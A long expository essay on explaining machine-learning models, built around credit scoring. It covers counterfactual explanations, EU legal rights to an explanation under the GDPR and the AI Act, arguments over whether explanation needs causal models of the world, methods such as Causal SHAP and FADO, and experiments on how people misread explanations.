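One can say something more precise about nearest inputs. Suppose the nearest approved input changes both Sara's income and her debt. Undoing either change would give an input even closer to her own. The model must refuse that input, since otherwise it would have been the nearest approved one. So every change on the list is needed, given the others. (This assumes that the search really did find the nearest input. Wachter and colleagues restart theirs from several random points because it can get stuck.)

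Wachter and colleagues also answer the charge of spurious correlation by treating a counterfactual explanation as a statement about what someone believes, which needn't match reality. If someone trusts a person because she is a Capricorn, her star sign explains the trust even though it has nothing to do with whether she is trustworthy. Similarly, income can explain Sara's score whether or not it affects repayment. Chou and colleagues' criticism is much stronger against someone who uses the explanation to draw conclusions about repayment.

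These replies only partly answer Baron's complaint. A nearest input reveals only some of the causes of a decision, even though "your income was too low" sounds like the whole reason. For the applicant with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in savings, "your salary was too low" and "your savings were too low" are equally true, and which one she hears depends on how the lender measures distance. She doesn't learn from either why the model gives savings five times the weight of salary, and she might want to object to that weighting.

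### What EU law asks for

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, contains a legally binding right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues had written in 2017 that it contained no such right.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract. It based the refusal on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at the assessment, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

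Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions such as this one. The Court read this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, mainly because people have a right to contest such decisions and can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for them.

An expert in the Austrian proceedings thought CK should get the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation has to let her understand which of her personal data the company used. The Court added that the Austrian court could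 find it sufficiently clear to tell her to what extent a variation in her data "would have led to a different result".

That last suggestion describes a causal explanation of the model, close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed. An associational explanation would probably fail the Court's test. Observational Shapley values, for example, can be nonzero for data that a model never uses, so CK couldn't learn from them which of her data the company had used.

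A single nearest input might not be enough either. The expert listed date of birth, address and sex among the personal data to disclose. If the nearest input changed only CK's address, she wouldn't learn whether her sex had also counted. A safer explanation would list all the data used and show how changing each item would have affected the result.

The Court's reasoning is about understanding and contesting a decision, so the changes needn't be ones that CK could make. She could object to the use of her date of birth even though she can't change it. The Court's test also doesn't oblige Dun & Bradstreet to say what would make her more likely to pay her phone bill, which would require a causal explanation of the world.

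Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to people significantly and adversely affected by a decision that relied on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Those affected can ask the deployer, the organisation that used the system, to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

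Article 86 seems to call for a causal explanation of the whole decision, with the model as one of its causes. A counterfactual explanation of the model provides only part of that. Suppose a loan officer sees the model's score and then decides. If she always follows the score, anything that would have changed the score enough would also have changed the decision. If she often overrules it, the applicant needs to know whether a higher score would have made any difference, and what else she considered. Like the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't seem to require an explanation of what causes repayment.

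It's less clear when people can start using this right. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment kept the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026, but postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems. Those sections will apply from December 2, 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

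Article 86 is in a different chapter. The amended list of starting dates, which Eduverse reproduces in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, makes no exception for it. In *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the law firm Steptoe interprets the amendment as changing only the dates of provisions it specifically addresses. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026.

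But the dates alone don't settle whether Article 86 covers credit scoring before December 2027, because the EU postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk until then, so Article 86 doesn't yet apply to any of them. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III and that legislators didn't change the article's starting date.

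In the meantime, she can rely on the GDPR if the lender's decision was fully automated and affected her significantly, because the amended AI Act leaves her rights under that law intact.

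## Whether explaining a model requires a causal model of the world

EU law doesn't seem to require a lender to explain what makes borrowers repay, but Karimi argues that nobody can fully explain a model without that kind of causal knowledge. XAI researchers disagree about definitions and use conflicting metrics, and many of them blame the lack of a correct explanation to compare a method's output against. Karimi thinks a correct standard does exist, the true structural causal model (SCM) of the system, and that researchers have hardly tried to find it.

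### Six questions and two theorems

He sorts what people ask of XAI into six questions and assigns each to a level of Pearl's hierarchy. The examples here use the card-only lender.

| Question | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What explains the distribution of the data? | Association | Why do card holders repay more often? |
| What underlying factors generate the data? | Association | Which unrecorded facts about borrowers affect repayment? |
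| How does the model transform inputs into outputs? | Intervention | What happens to the score if the card entry changes? |
| How do the model's internal mechanisms function? | Intervention | What happens if an engineer overwrites the node that stores the card entry? |
| Why does the model make a specific decision for a given input? | Counterfactual | Why did this applicant score 58%? |
| Why would the decision differ if the input had been different? | Counterfactual | Why would she have scored 82% with a card? |

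Karimi defines an answer as "accurate and complete" if it is exactly what the true SCM predicts. His sufficiency theorem states that anyone with full access to the true SCM can answer all six questions accurately and completely, provided that there are no causal loops or unmeasured confounders and that the background factors are well defined. The proof takes the questions in turn:

1. The equations and the probabilities of the background factors determine how often every combination of values occurs. They also show which underlying factors generate the data.
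2. Following the equations from the inputs, through any internal variables, to the output shows how the model works.
3. To explain a single decision, one infers the background factors from what happened, changes the input and runs the equations again.

The necessity theorem concerns someone who has a different SCM, with at least one wrong equation or the wrong probabilities for the background factors. It states that this SCM will fail to answer at least one of the six questions accurately and completely. The proof is by contradiction:

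1. Suppose the wrong SCM answers all six questions correctly.
2. It differs from the true SCM, so it gives a different distribution, a different result for some intervention, or a different counterfactual.
3. One of the six questions is about that difference, so the wrong SCM gets it wrong after all.

The proof depends on an assumption, which he lists separately, that any two different SCMs of the kind under consideration differ in the answer to at least one of the six questions.

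### How much the theorems prove

The sufficiency theorem nearly restates the definition of a correct answer, which is whatever answer the true SCM gives. Its limited substance comes from Pearl's earlier work, which shows how to compute answers at all three levels from an SCM.

The necessity theorem also follows quickly from the assumption. Any two different SCMs give different answers to at least one question. The true SCM's answers are correct by definition, so any other SCM must give at least one wrong answer.

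The assumption isn't always true, either. In the first section, a borrower with a secure job repaid if her luck score, between 0 and 100, was below 90. Someone could instead subtract each score from 100 and hold that she repays if the result is above 10. That equation is different, but it gives the same answer for every prediction, experiment and counterfactual about borrowers. Karimi could exclude such duplicates from the SCMs under consideration, and then any SCM that gives the right answers would meet a user's needs.

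In his appendix, he makes the stronger claim that these questions cannot be answered without the true SCM. In arguing for this, he conflates the lender's model with the world. He writes that without causal information, one can only estimate how a model transforms inputs into outputs from observations, as P(Y | X), and that hidden confounders or reverse causation may then mislead. Those problems are obstacles to explaining repayment, but not to explaining the score, because one can rerun the model with different inputs.

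Karimi does draw this distinction elsewhere, separating f from the causal model of the world in a footnote and assigning questions about a model's architecture to "the model's SCM" and questions about its environment to "the world's SCM". But the sufficiency theorem uses only the SCM of the process that generated the data for all six questions. An SCM of how borrowers come to have jobs, cards and debts doesn't contain the lender's model, so it can't show what that model does with an application.

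One could repair the theorem by adding the lender's model to the SCM of the borrowers. Answering each question would then require only part of the combined SCM. Someone who wants to know how the card entry affects the score needs only f. An applicant who asks what a secure job would do to her score needs f and some knowledge of how jobs lead to cards. Only someone who asks about repayment itself needs to know what causes repayment.

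Most users also need an answer to only one of the six questions, and the necessity theorem guarantees only that a wrong SCM will answer some question incorrectly. Suppose an analyst wrongly believes that the original lender's card helps people find secure jobs. She can still predict correctly that 82% of card holders will repay, and that changing the card entry will raise the score by 24 points. Her mistake would matter if she recommended sending everyone a card.

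Even a question about the world may not need a full SCM. Assigning cards by lottery would let researchers estimate the card's average effect on repayment without writing any equations. Karimi accepts that SCMs are only one framework for causal questions. Another framework, potential outcomes, can express how sleeping eight hours instead of four affects mood on average. He considers it less suited to asking what one person's mood would have been today had they slept a different amount.

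According to Flaxman and colleagues, Lee, Plečko and Bareinboim prove in a May 2026 technical report that no method can satisfy all the requirements on explanations without causal assumptions. As with the six questions, how much this result matters in practice depends on whether a user needs all the requirements at once.

### The true causal model as an ideal

Karimi anticipates the charge of circularity and replies that the theorems describe an ideal, like the Bayes optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors possible on a task. Researchers rarely have that classifier but keep trying to approximate it. He admits that he is replacing one hard problem with another, but thinks it is better to work openly on the hard problem than to keep inventing methods that nobody can evaluate.

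The comparison helps explain what he wants, but progress is harder to measure for causal models than for spam filters. Nobody knows the best possible spam filter, yet counting two filters' mistakes on new emails usually shows which is closer to it. Two causal models of borrowers may predict new records equally well even though only one is right about the card. Choosing between them takes an experiment or outside knowledge. Explanations of f itself can already be tested by rerunning the model.

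His better argument for causal knowledge is that when circumstances change, typically only one causal mechanism changes and the others stay as they were. Suppose the original lender starts giving its cards to a random half of its borrowers. Holders and non-holders would then both repay 70% of the time, so the old gap of 24 points would disappear. People with secure jobs would still repay 90% of the time, and the rest 50%. Jobs would therefore still explain repayment under the new policy, but cards would not. This is a strong reason to want a causal explanation of the world if one intends to act in it, but no reason to withdraw the statement that a card adds 24 points to the score, which remains true until the lender retrains its model.

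Karimi also concedes that correlation-based explanations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on the user's objective. This greatly weakens the claim that every explanation needs the true SCM.

### Different purposes, different explanations

Pluralists begin where that concession ends. They hold that there are several kinds of explanation, none of them basic, and that the purpose determines which one somebody should give. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four:

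- A diagnostic explanation identifies what in the model contributed to a particular output. Yao puts LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps here. (A saliency map highlights the pixels to which an output is most sensitive.)
- An expectation explanation identifies regularities in the model's behavior, such as a guarantee that small changes to an image won't change its classification.
- An explication explanation makes an output understandable to a particular person.
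- A role explanation justifies using the model in its social setting, for example by showing who reviews its decisions and which regulations it meets.

The kinds of explanation differ in what one would change to get a better result. To change an output, one intervenes on the trained model. To get broader guarantees, one intervenes on its architecture. If people don't understand an output, one changes how they receive it. If the model doesn't fit its role, one may need new operating procedures or rules.

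Yao uses the example of a wrong prescription to show why one kind of explanation can't replace another. Learning that a qualified doctor wrote it tells us that the person was allowed to prescribe, but not whether the doctor made an error of judgment or a diagnostic tool failed. The kinds can still depend on each other. A loan applicant may fully understand an explanation that misdescribes the lender's model, so a good explication also needs an accurate diagnosis.

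Yao relies on Woodward's account of causes, so all four kinds of explanation are meant to identify something one could change. Yao's argument is therefore not a defence of associational explanation.

The four kinds also don't include an explanation of the target, such as what makes borrowers repay, though the role explanation comes closest. A lender that wants to justify using the card-only model should consider whether applicants will get cards just to raise their scores, which would make the model less accurate if cards don't affect repayment. The lender therefore needs some causal knowledge of the world to justify using the model, but not to tell an applicant how the model produced her score.

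Pluralists seem right that a user's purpose determines which question to answer. But if an applicant wants to become more likely to repay, no statement about f will help her, however well presented. She needs a causal explanation of the world, which is much harder to obtain.

### Several causal graphs for the same data

Suppose a researcher has records of how much people exercise, how well they sleep and how good their mood is, and wants to know what improves mood. She measures each variable in standard deviations. Exercise and sleep have a correlation of 0.6, sleep and mood 0.5, and exercise and mood 0.3. Since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the link between exercise and mood disappears among people who sleep equally well. If all the effects are linear and the noise follows a normal distribution, these causal graphs fit her data equally well:

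| Causal graph | Effect on mood of one more unit of exercise | Effect on mood of one more unit of sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise → sleep → mood | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Mood → sleep → exercise | 0 | 0 |
| Exercise ← sleep → mood | 0 | 0.5 |

More records would make the correlations more precise but would not help a user choose among causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Researchers call such a set of graphs a Markov equivalence class.

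She can rule out one other graph, in which exercise and mood both affect sleep, making sleep a collider, because exercise and mood would then be uncorrelated overall. Many causal discovery methods look for colliders to work out which way the arrows point. Karimi lists colliders among the structures that could make two variables associated, but a collider does this only if someone selects cases based on its value.

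Hidden confounders add possibilities. Stress, which she hasn't recorded, might harm both sleep and mood, while sleep affects exercise. The three correlations could still be exactly the same, but a sleeping pill would then have no effect on anyone's mood.

Having more variables provides more clues about the causal structure but also more ways to get it wrong. Karimi notes that causal discovery methods usually assume that no hidden common causes exist and that independence in the data reflects the causal structure. He adds that the number of records these methods need can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

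Some methods return a single complete graph anyway, by scoring candidate graphs on how well they fit the data. Buijsman's *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* describes one by Kalainathan and colleagues. It trains neural networks to generate data according to different graphs, then picks the graph whose data another network is worst at distinguishing from the real data. In 100 runs on the same dataset, the method found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. It found another true arrow in only four runs. One false arrow appeared in 95 runs, so even an arrow that turns up in nearly every run may be wrong.

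### Supplying the causal knowledge by hand

Zhao and Hastie get a causal claim about the world out of an ordinary predictive model by adding knowledge that the model lacks. They observe that a partial dependence plot uses the same formula as Pearl's back-door adjustment. With n records, in which the other inputs have the values cᵢ, the plot's height at X = x is

(1/n) × Σ f(x, cᵢ)

This average estimates P(Y | do(X = x)) if f accurately estimates the probability of Y for each combination of inputs and the other inputs meet the back-door condition from the first section. That condition rules out remaining confounders and inputs that are effects of X. Zhao and Hastie therefore ask for both an accurate model and a causal diagram based on knowledge of the subject.

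The two lenders with identical records show how a plot can mislead without a causal model of the world. The card-and-job model's plot for the card is flat at 70%. This is correct at the original lender, where jobs lead to cards and the card has no effect on repayment. At the lender whose card comes with a recruitment service, the card affects repayment by helping people get jobs, so the plot, which holds the job fixed, misses an effect of 24 points.

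For the card-only model, the plot rises from 58% to 82%. Read causally, this rise is correct at the lender with the recruitment service but wrong at the original lender, where the model omits a confounder. Adding an input can therefore make a causal reading wrong as well as right, and which has happened can't be determined from either model's accuracy.

### Learning the graph from the data

Causal Shapley values, discussed earlier, also need someone to supply a causal structure. The method in *Causal SHAP* tries to learn it:

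1. An algorithm called PC, which works much like the FCI algorithm described earlier, learns a causal graph from the data but may leave the direction of some links open.
2. Another algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each arrow by regression. Where the graph leaves a direction open, it considers the different possibilities. Multiplying strengths along each path to the target, and adding up the paths, gives each feature's total effect.
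3. The method computes Shapley values, using the graph to fill in features whose values it hasn't set.
4. It multiplies each feature's value by that feature's share of all the total effects. Then it rescales the results so that they add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

Because of the last step, the score explains neither the model nor the world. A feature with no causal path to the target gets zero, even if the model relies on it. Given a correct graph of the original lender's borrowers, the method would give the card zero for the card-only model and attribute the output entirely to the job, which that model doesn't read. An applicant who wanted to know what had lowered her score would get the wrong answer.

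It also assumes that there are no hidden variables, and even when that is true, the PC algorithm can't always recover the graph. Card, job and repayment form the same pattern as exercise, sleep and mood, so PC could not use the records alone to distinguish the two lenders.

A test of Causal SHAP used simulated data in which smoking and stress affect both the risk of lung cancer and how much coffee people drink, but coffee has no effect on cancer. A standard version of SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, while Causal SHAP gave it zero. Causal SHAP gave smoking a score of 5.35 and stress 0.26, close to the "ground truth" values of 5.22 and 0.25.

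That ground truth came from applying ordinary SHAP to the features without coffee. A method therefore does well in the comparison if it matches the explanation one would get with coffee left out. If the model did use the coffee entry, as the standard score suggests, then 1.95 may describe that model accurately.

On real data, the researchers added features in order of importance and measured how well a model could then identify patients. They used AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP's ordering averaged 0.8594, against 0.8589 for the next best method. For colorectal cancer, the averages were 0.6271 and 0.6263. These leads are far smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.02. Even large leads would not show that the learned graphs were right, because the test measures prediction.

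### Learning from simulated worlds

FADO, the method of Flaxman and colleagues, doesn't explain a predictive model at all. It takes a table of features and outcomes and estimates how much the outcome would change if one set a feature one standard deviation above its average instead of one below:

τᵢ = (E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]) / σ_Y

Here E is the average, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of the outcome. To train FADO, the researchers generated tables from random SCMs of 11 types. They knew the equations behind each table, so they could calculate the true effects and train a neural network to predict them from the table alone. A user gives the network a real table and gets an estimate of every feature's effect in about a second.

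For this to work, the table must contain some clue to the direction of causation. The shape of the noise can provide one. Suppose X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y is X plus independent noise that is also 1 or −1 with equal probability. The best straight-line prediction of Y from X is Y = X, and its error is 1 or −1 whatever X is. The best straight-line prediction of X from Y is X = Y/2, and its error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but 1 or −1 when Y is 0. The errors depend on the predictor only when we predict the cause from the effect. If X and the noise are both normally distributed, the errors are independent of the predictor in both directions, so they don't show which variable is the cause.

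LiNGAM, an older method, uses this clue directly and assumes that effects are linear and that there are no hidden confounders. The researchers compared FADO with it and with other methods on 500 new simulated systems of each kind. With five features, the correlations between estimated and true effects were:

| Simulated systems | FADO | LiNGAM | SHAP | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
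| Linear, noise not normal | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Linear, normal noise | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Polynomial | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Hidden confounder | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

SHAP is meant to explain a model's predictions, so its low figures aren't a fault. FADO's high figures show that it works well on systems like those it was trained on. Using it for real borrowers requires the causal assumption that they resemble at least one of those systems, which a user can't check from the table.

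Flaxman and colleagues also work out a case where the data don't show whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Suppose X and Y have a correlation of 0.6 and both follow a normal distribution. If X causes Y, the effect of X is 1.2. If Y causes X, it is zero. If the training systems included both kinds equally often, the best estimate by FADO's standard would be 0.6. Its squared error is 0.36 in both cases, and no method that uses only such data can guarantee a smaller one. A user could easily mistake 0.6 for evidence of a moderate effect.

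Users can't reliably detect this from FADO's error bars. For linear systems with normal noise, its 95% intervals contained the true effect of a real cause only about 25% of the time.

FADO's results on real data were mixed. In one marketing experiment, a retailer sent an e-mail to randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. The researchers added columns to the data, including a noisy copy of the outcome, and ran FADO without specifying which column recorded the e-mail. The e-mail's effect was 0.22 in the experiment, but FADO estimated it at −0.01. It estimated an effect of 1.03 for the copy of the outcome, although changing that column would not make anyone visit the site. In simulations, by contrast, FADO had correctly estimated an effect of almost exactly zero for features caused by the outcome.

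FADO did better on 124 randomised trials without added columns, where its estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results. But random assignment removes confounding, so a plain comparison of treated and untreated people would have been enough to estimate the effect. In a laboratory light tunnel, FADO estimated that a passive infrared sensor had an effect of 0.92 on the measured light, more than any of the actual causes. The sensor does not affect the light, but its readings are almost completely determined by the settings that do.

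The two lenders have identical records, so FADO would return the same estimate for the card at both and be wrong about at least one. Flaxman and colleagues say that only further assumptions or interventions can resolve such cases, and that otherwise a method should return no estimate. They suggest using FADO alongside SHAP, since a disagreement between the two methods may show that a model relies on an association that isn't causal. If SHAP gave the card a high score and FADO put its effect on repayment near zero, a lender would have a good reason to test the card on a few hundred randomly chosen borrowers before sending it to everyone.

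## What people infer from the explanations they are given

A lender's explanation can be accurate and still mislead the person who reads it. An applicant who learns that the premium card would have raised her score may conclude that it would also make her more likely to repay. Several experiments have tested whether people make this kind of mistake.

### Advising Tom

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, asked 93 people from an online panel to advise an imaginary friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. The participants considered nine features, one at a time. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise a salary. Owning an office plant is probably unrelated to salary, and renting a penthouse is more likely to be a result of a high salary than a cause.

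The researchers assigned people at random to three groups:

- The control group (30 people) heard nothing about AI.
- The prediction group (31 people) learned that an AI system used these features and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- The explanation group (32 people) also read a counterfactual explanation for each feature, for instance that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

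Everyone then rated each feature from 0 to 100 on two questions about the world: whether they would expect employees with the feature to earn more (association), and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of raising his salary (cause).

The explanation group was more willing to recommend acting on the features than either of the other groups. In both comparisons p was below .001, so a difference this large would arise in fewer than 1 in 1,000 experiments if the explanations had no effect. But the explanation group didn't rate the features as significantly better predictors of salary than the prediction group did (p = .36). The explanations therefore seem to have changed people's beliefs about causes without changing their beliefs about associations.

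The groups' recommendations did not differ significantly for education or for working in the private or public sector, perhaps because people already thought that these affect salary. The difference came from the other features. Ratings for the office plant were low in every group but higher among people who had read the explanation.

Tešić and Hahn call this change in beliefs unjustified. One could reply that an association is some evidence of a cause, so people who learn that a system relies on a feature may reasonably become a little more willing to try it. This defence is weaker because the explanation group did not also rate the features as better predictors.

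The effect was small, and Tešić and Hahn acknowledge that they had too few participants to study it well. The evidence may also be weaker than the p-values indicate, because the test seems to have treated nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine people. Someone who readily gives advice is likely to do so for all nine features. Tešić and Hahn report a test statistic of 27 for the recommendations, with group differences accounting for 3% of the variation. The usual formula gives 3% if the sample size is the 837 ratings, (27 − 2)/(837 − 3) = 0.03, but 28% if it is the 93 people, (27 − 2)/(93 − 3) = 0.28.

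### A warning about correlation

The second experiment repeated the task with 271 new people. Half of each group also saw an "Important note" at the start and again before they answered the questions. The explanation group's note said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with a higher salary need not cause one, and that the explanations were also about those correlations.

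The warning made the explanation group less willing to recommend acting on the features (p = .01). Their ratings no longer differed significantly from the prediction group's (p = .63), but they were still higher than the control group's (p = .002 or less). The table gives the p-values for recommendations among people who saw no warning.

| Groups compared | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
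| Explanation and control | below .001 | below .001 |
| Explanation and prediction | below .001 | .02 |
| Prediction and control | .74 | below .001 |

(The main text gives .02 for the prediction and control groups in the second experiment, but Tešić and Hahn's full table of comparisons gives it for the explanation and prediction groups.)

In the larger experiment, just learning that an AI system used the features made people more willing to recommend them. The warning did not significantly reduce this effect in the prediction group (p = .39). It seems to have removed roughly the extra willingness that the counterfactual explanations had added, but people who knew about the system were still more willing to act than people who didn't.

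The warning could also cause a different mistake. It describes the explanations as correlational, but a counterfactual explanation also describes what would have changed the prediction. Someone who took the warning seriously might doubt that a different entry would have changed the prediction, and the experiment didn't measure that. A lender could instead write, "With a premium card, our model would have given you a higher score. We do not know whether getting one would make you more likely to repay." Tešić and Hahn did not test a warning like this, which separates the two claims.

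### "If" and "because"

Other experiments test whether explanations help people predict what a system will do. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, showed 127 people an app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses the person's weight, sex, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether they have eaten. The participants guessed the app's decision in 40 cases. After each guess, they saw the right answer with either an explanation or a plain description. They then guessed 40 more cases without feedback.

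| Group | What people read about John | Correct guesses | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | With 3 units instead of 4, he would have been under the limit | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | He is over the limit because he drank 4 units | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | He is over the limit | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group guessed significantly better than the control group, but the difference was fewer than four correct answers in 80. The causal group's accuracy did not differ significantly from either group's. People found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than causal ones and trusted the app more when they read them, but did not learn significantly more from them.

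Both kinds of sentence report causes of the app's decision, so the experiment doesn't compare causal explanations with associational ones. The "because" sentence only leaves out how much less John would have had to drink to change the decision. The app also uses a standard formula for blood alcohol, so anyone who took its explanations as facts about the human body would have been mostly right. The experiment therefore couldn't detect the confusion that Tešić and Hahn found.

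Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared the two wordings again with 177 people and added a subject that few people know about. Half of the participants saw the alcohol app, and the other half saw an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. For the chemical cases, the researchers relabelled the alcohol cases, changing units of alcohol to pH, for example. People rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but they predicted the apps' decisions equally well with either wording (p = .71). They were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals, where guessing would give 50%.

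In a second experiment, 173 other people said whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Their choices agreed with the app somewhat more often after counterfactual explanations. But when the app judged the situation dangerous, "because" explanations led to more agreement. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation has more influence when it explicitly mentions the bad outcome.

A choice counted as accurate if it agreed with the app, even if it was wrong about the chemicals. The explanations were true of the app, but the app's rule was a formula for blood alcohol with new labels. Someone who learned that rule would have scored well without learning anything about chemical safety. Predicting a model well therefore doesn't show that someone understands its subject.

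Prior knowledge gives people some protection against wrong explanations. In two further experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed all of the apps' decisions. People found the explanations less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, and their answers agreed with the app less often. They could recognise that drinking on an empty stomach doesn't keep anyone under the limit, but they didn't know enough about pH to spot similar errors. Tešić and Hahn likewise expect counterfactual explanations to affect causal beliefs at least as much in unfamiliar subjects as in familiar ones. In a study of 160 people, *Don't Be Fooled* found that wrong explanations, even when given with correct advice, led people to adopt flawed reasoning that hindered them in later tasks.

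Results on counterfactual explanations also differ between studies. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results that these explanations may make people worse at predicting outcomes than no explanation, perhaps by drawing attention to the few variables that a person could change. It also reports that people wrongly thought Shapley explanations showed them what to do. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests whether AI models can stand in for human participants, nevertheless treats "counterfactual > causal > control" as the fixed human ordering. That standard is too firm, because only the counterfactual and control conditions differed significantly in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

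### Conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

People also misread an explanation of a model as answering questions about the model that it doesn't answer. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning and showed them how a model had scored Alex, an applicant for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three explanations in turn: SHAP attributions, a counterfactual explanation, and response curves, which show how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. The researchers asked which features had the biggest impact on his score, whether a given feature had helped or hurt him, what would happen if it increased, and what he could change to get a score of 50.

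No single explanation could answer all of these questions, but people seldom noticed. They usually answered the remaining questions by making an assumption about how the explanation worked.

| Explanation | What people assumed it showed | People (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | What would happen if a feature increased | 4 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most to the current score | 7 |
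| Response curves | Which features mattered most to the current score | 9 |
| Response curves | How the same features would affect other applicants | 9 |

A negative contribution doesn't show whether a feature's value is too high or too low. If Alex's six existing loans lower his score by 5 points, six could be too many or too few. Yet one interviewee reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be too low. A counterfactual explanation, in turn, doesn't show which feature mattered most. An applicant with average savings might have an attribution of zero for savings, yet saving slightly more could be the smallest change that gets her approved.

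The inference from response curves is easier to defend. One person, asked which feature had the biggest impact, chose the one with the steepest curve. Xuan and colleagues count this as an error because the curve doesn't measure how much the feature contributed to the current score. But "impact" has no single definition, as the disagreements over Shapley values show. On Woodward's theory, it is reasonable to judge a feature's importance by how much the score would change if someone changed the feature. Some of the errors may therefore come from the wording of the question.

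Showing people more explanations didn't reliably help. The interviewees next saw all three explanations side by side, which together answered every question, but many kept relying on the one they liked best and either ignored the others or used them to confirm what they already thought. A chatbot that answered questions by producing a suitable explanation also left many of the misunderstandings in place. One person read the attributions but still believed that the features in the counterfactual explanation must be the important ones, because the chatbot had never said why that inference was wrong.

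Xuan and colleagues then designed a chatbot that tells users why an explanation can't answer their question, and tested it with 316 people. Each person saw either attributions or response curves for two applicants. One group had only the explanation and a brief note on what it showed. A second group could also ask the chatbot about the explanation. For a third group, the chatbot also produced another explanation that did answer the question.

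Afterwards, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people answered those six correctly.

| | Explanation only | Chatbot states the limits | Chatbot also gives another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Response curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

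With the chatbot, people seemed to get better at telling which questions the explanation could answer, rather than just choosing "cannot tell" more often. If they had only chosen "cannot tell" more often, they should have done worse on the four questions that the explanation could answer. For attributions, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to 79.2% when the chatbot stated the explanation's limits, and to 80.4% when it also gave another explanation. For response curves, the chatbot that did both raised accuracy by 13.4 points.

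Even the people given the most help missed more than a third of the limits, and they took the test minutes after using the chatbot. No group received the additional explanations without the statement of limits, so the claim that more explanations aren't enough rests on the nine interviews. The experiment also left out counterfactual explanations.

All ten questions were about the model, so someone could answer them all correctly and still believe that raising Alex's score would make him better at repaying his debts. Tešić and Hahn warned about this confusion between the model and the world. A loan applicant could also confuse one explanation of the model with another, which is the problem Xuan and colleagues' chatbot addressed.

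In the chatbot's logs, people often seemed to want to know things an explanation can't show. A language model classified 77.5% of their questions as going beyond the explanation they were given. When the explanation gave attributions, these questions were most often about what the applicant should do.

### Doctors and researchers

Most participants in these experiments were lay people with nothing at stake. Experts' knowledge of the subject may help them reject absurd claims, but plausible ones can still mislead them.

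*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) describes ten doctors who reviewed several kinds of explanation for three patients, including counterfactual statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". The doctors rated these statements 4.2 out of 5 on average, and one comment praised them for providing "actionable guidance for patient counseling". But the 15% is a change in the model's prediction, and the sentence leaves out the word "predicted". Clinical trials give doctors good reasons to lower cholesterol, which makes the sentence easy to accept, but those trials don't show that this patient's risk would fall by 15%. The study recorded the doctors' opinions of the explanations, so it doesn't show how many of them took the figure as a fact about patients.

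Researchers make similar mistakes in published applied papers, according to Sarpong and Commey. One is to claim that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. In the earlier example of a score equal to twice the applicant's income, income had an interventional Shapley value of −2, but one more unit of income would have raised the score by 2, so even the direction of the claimed change is wrong. Another is to claim that a feature with a higher attribution is more important for the underlying phenomenon, although the attribution describes only the model. Sarpong and Commey don't count how often either claim occurs.

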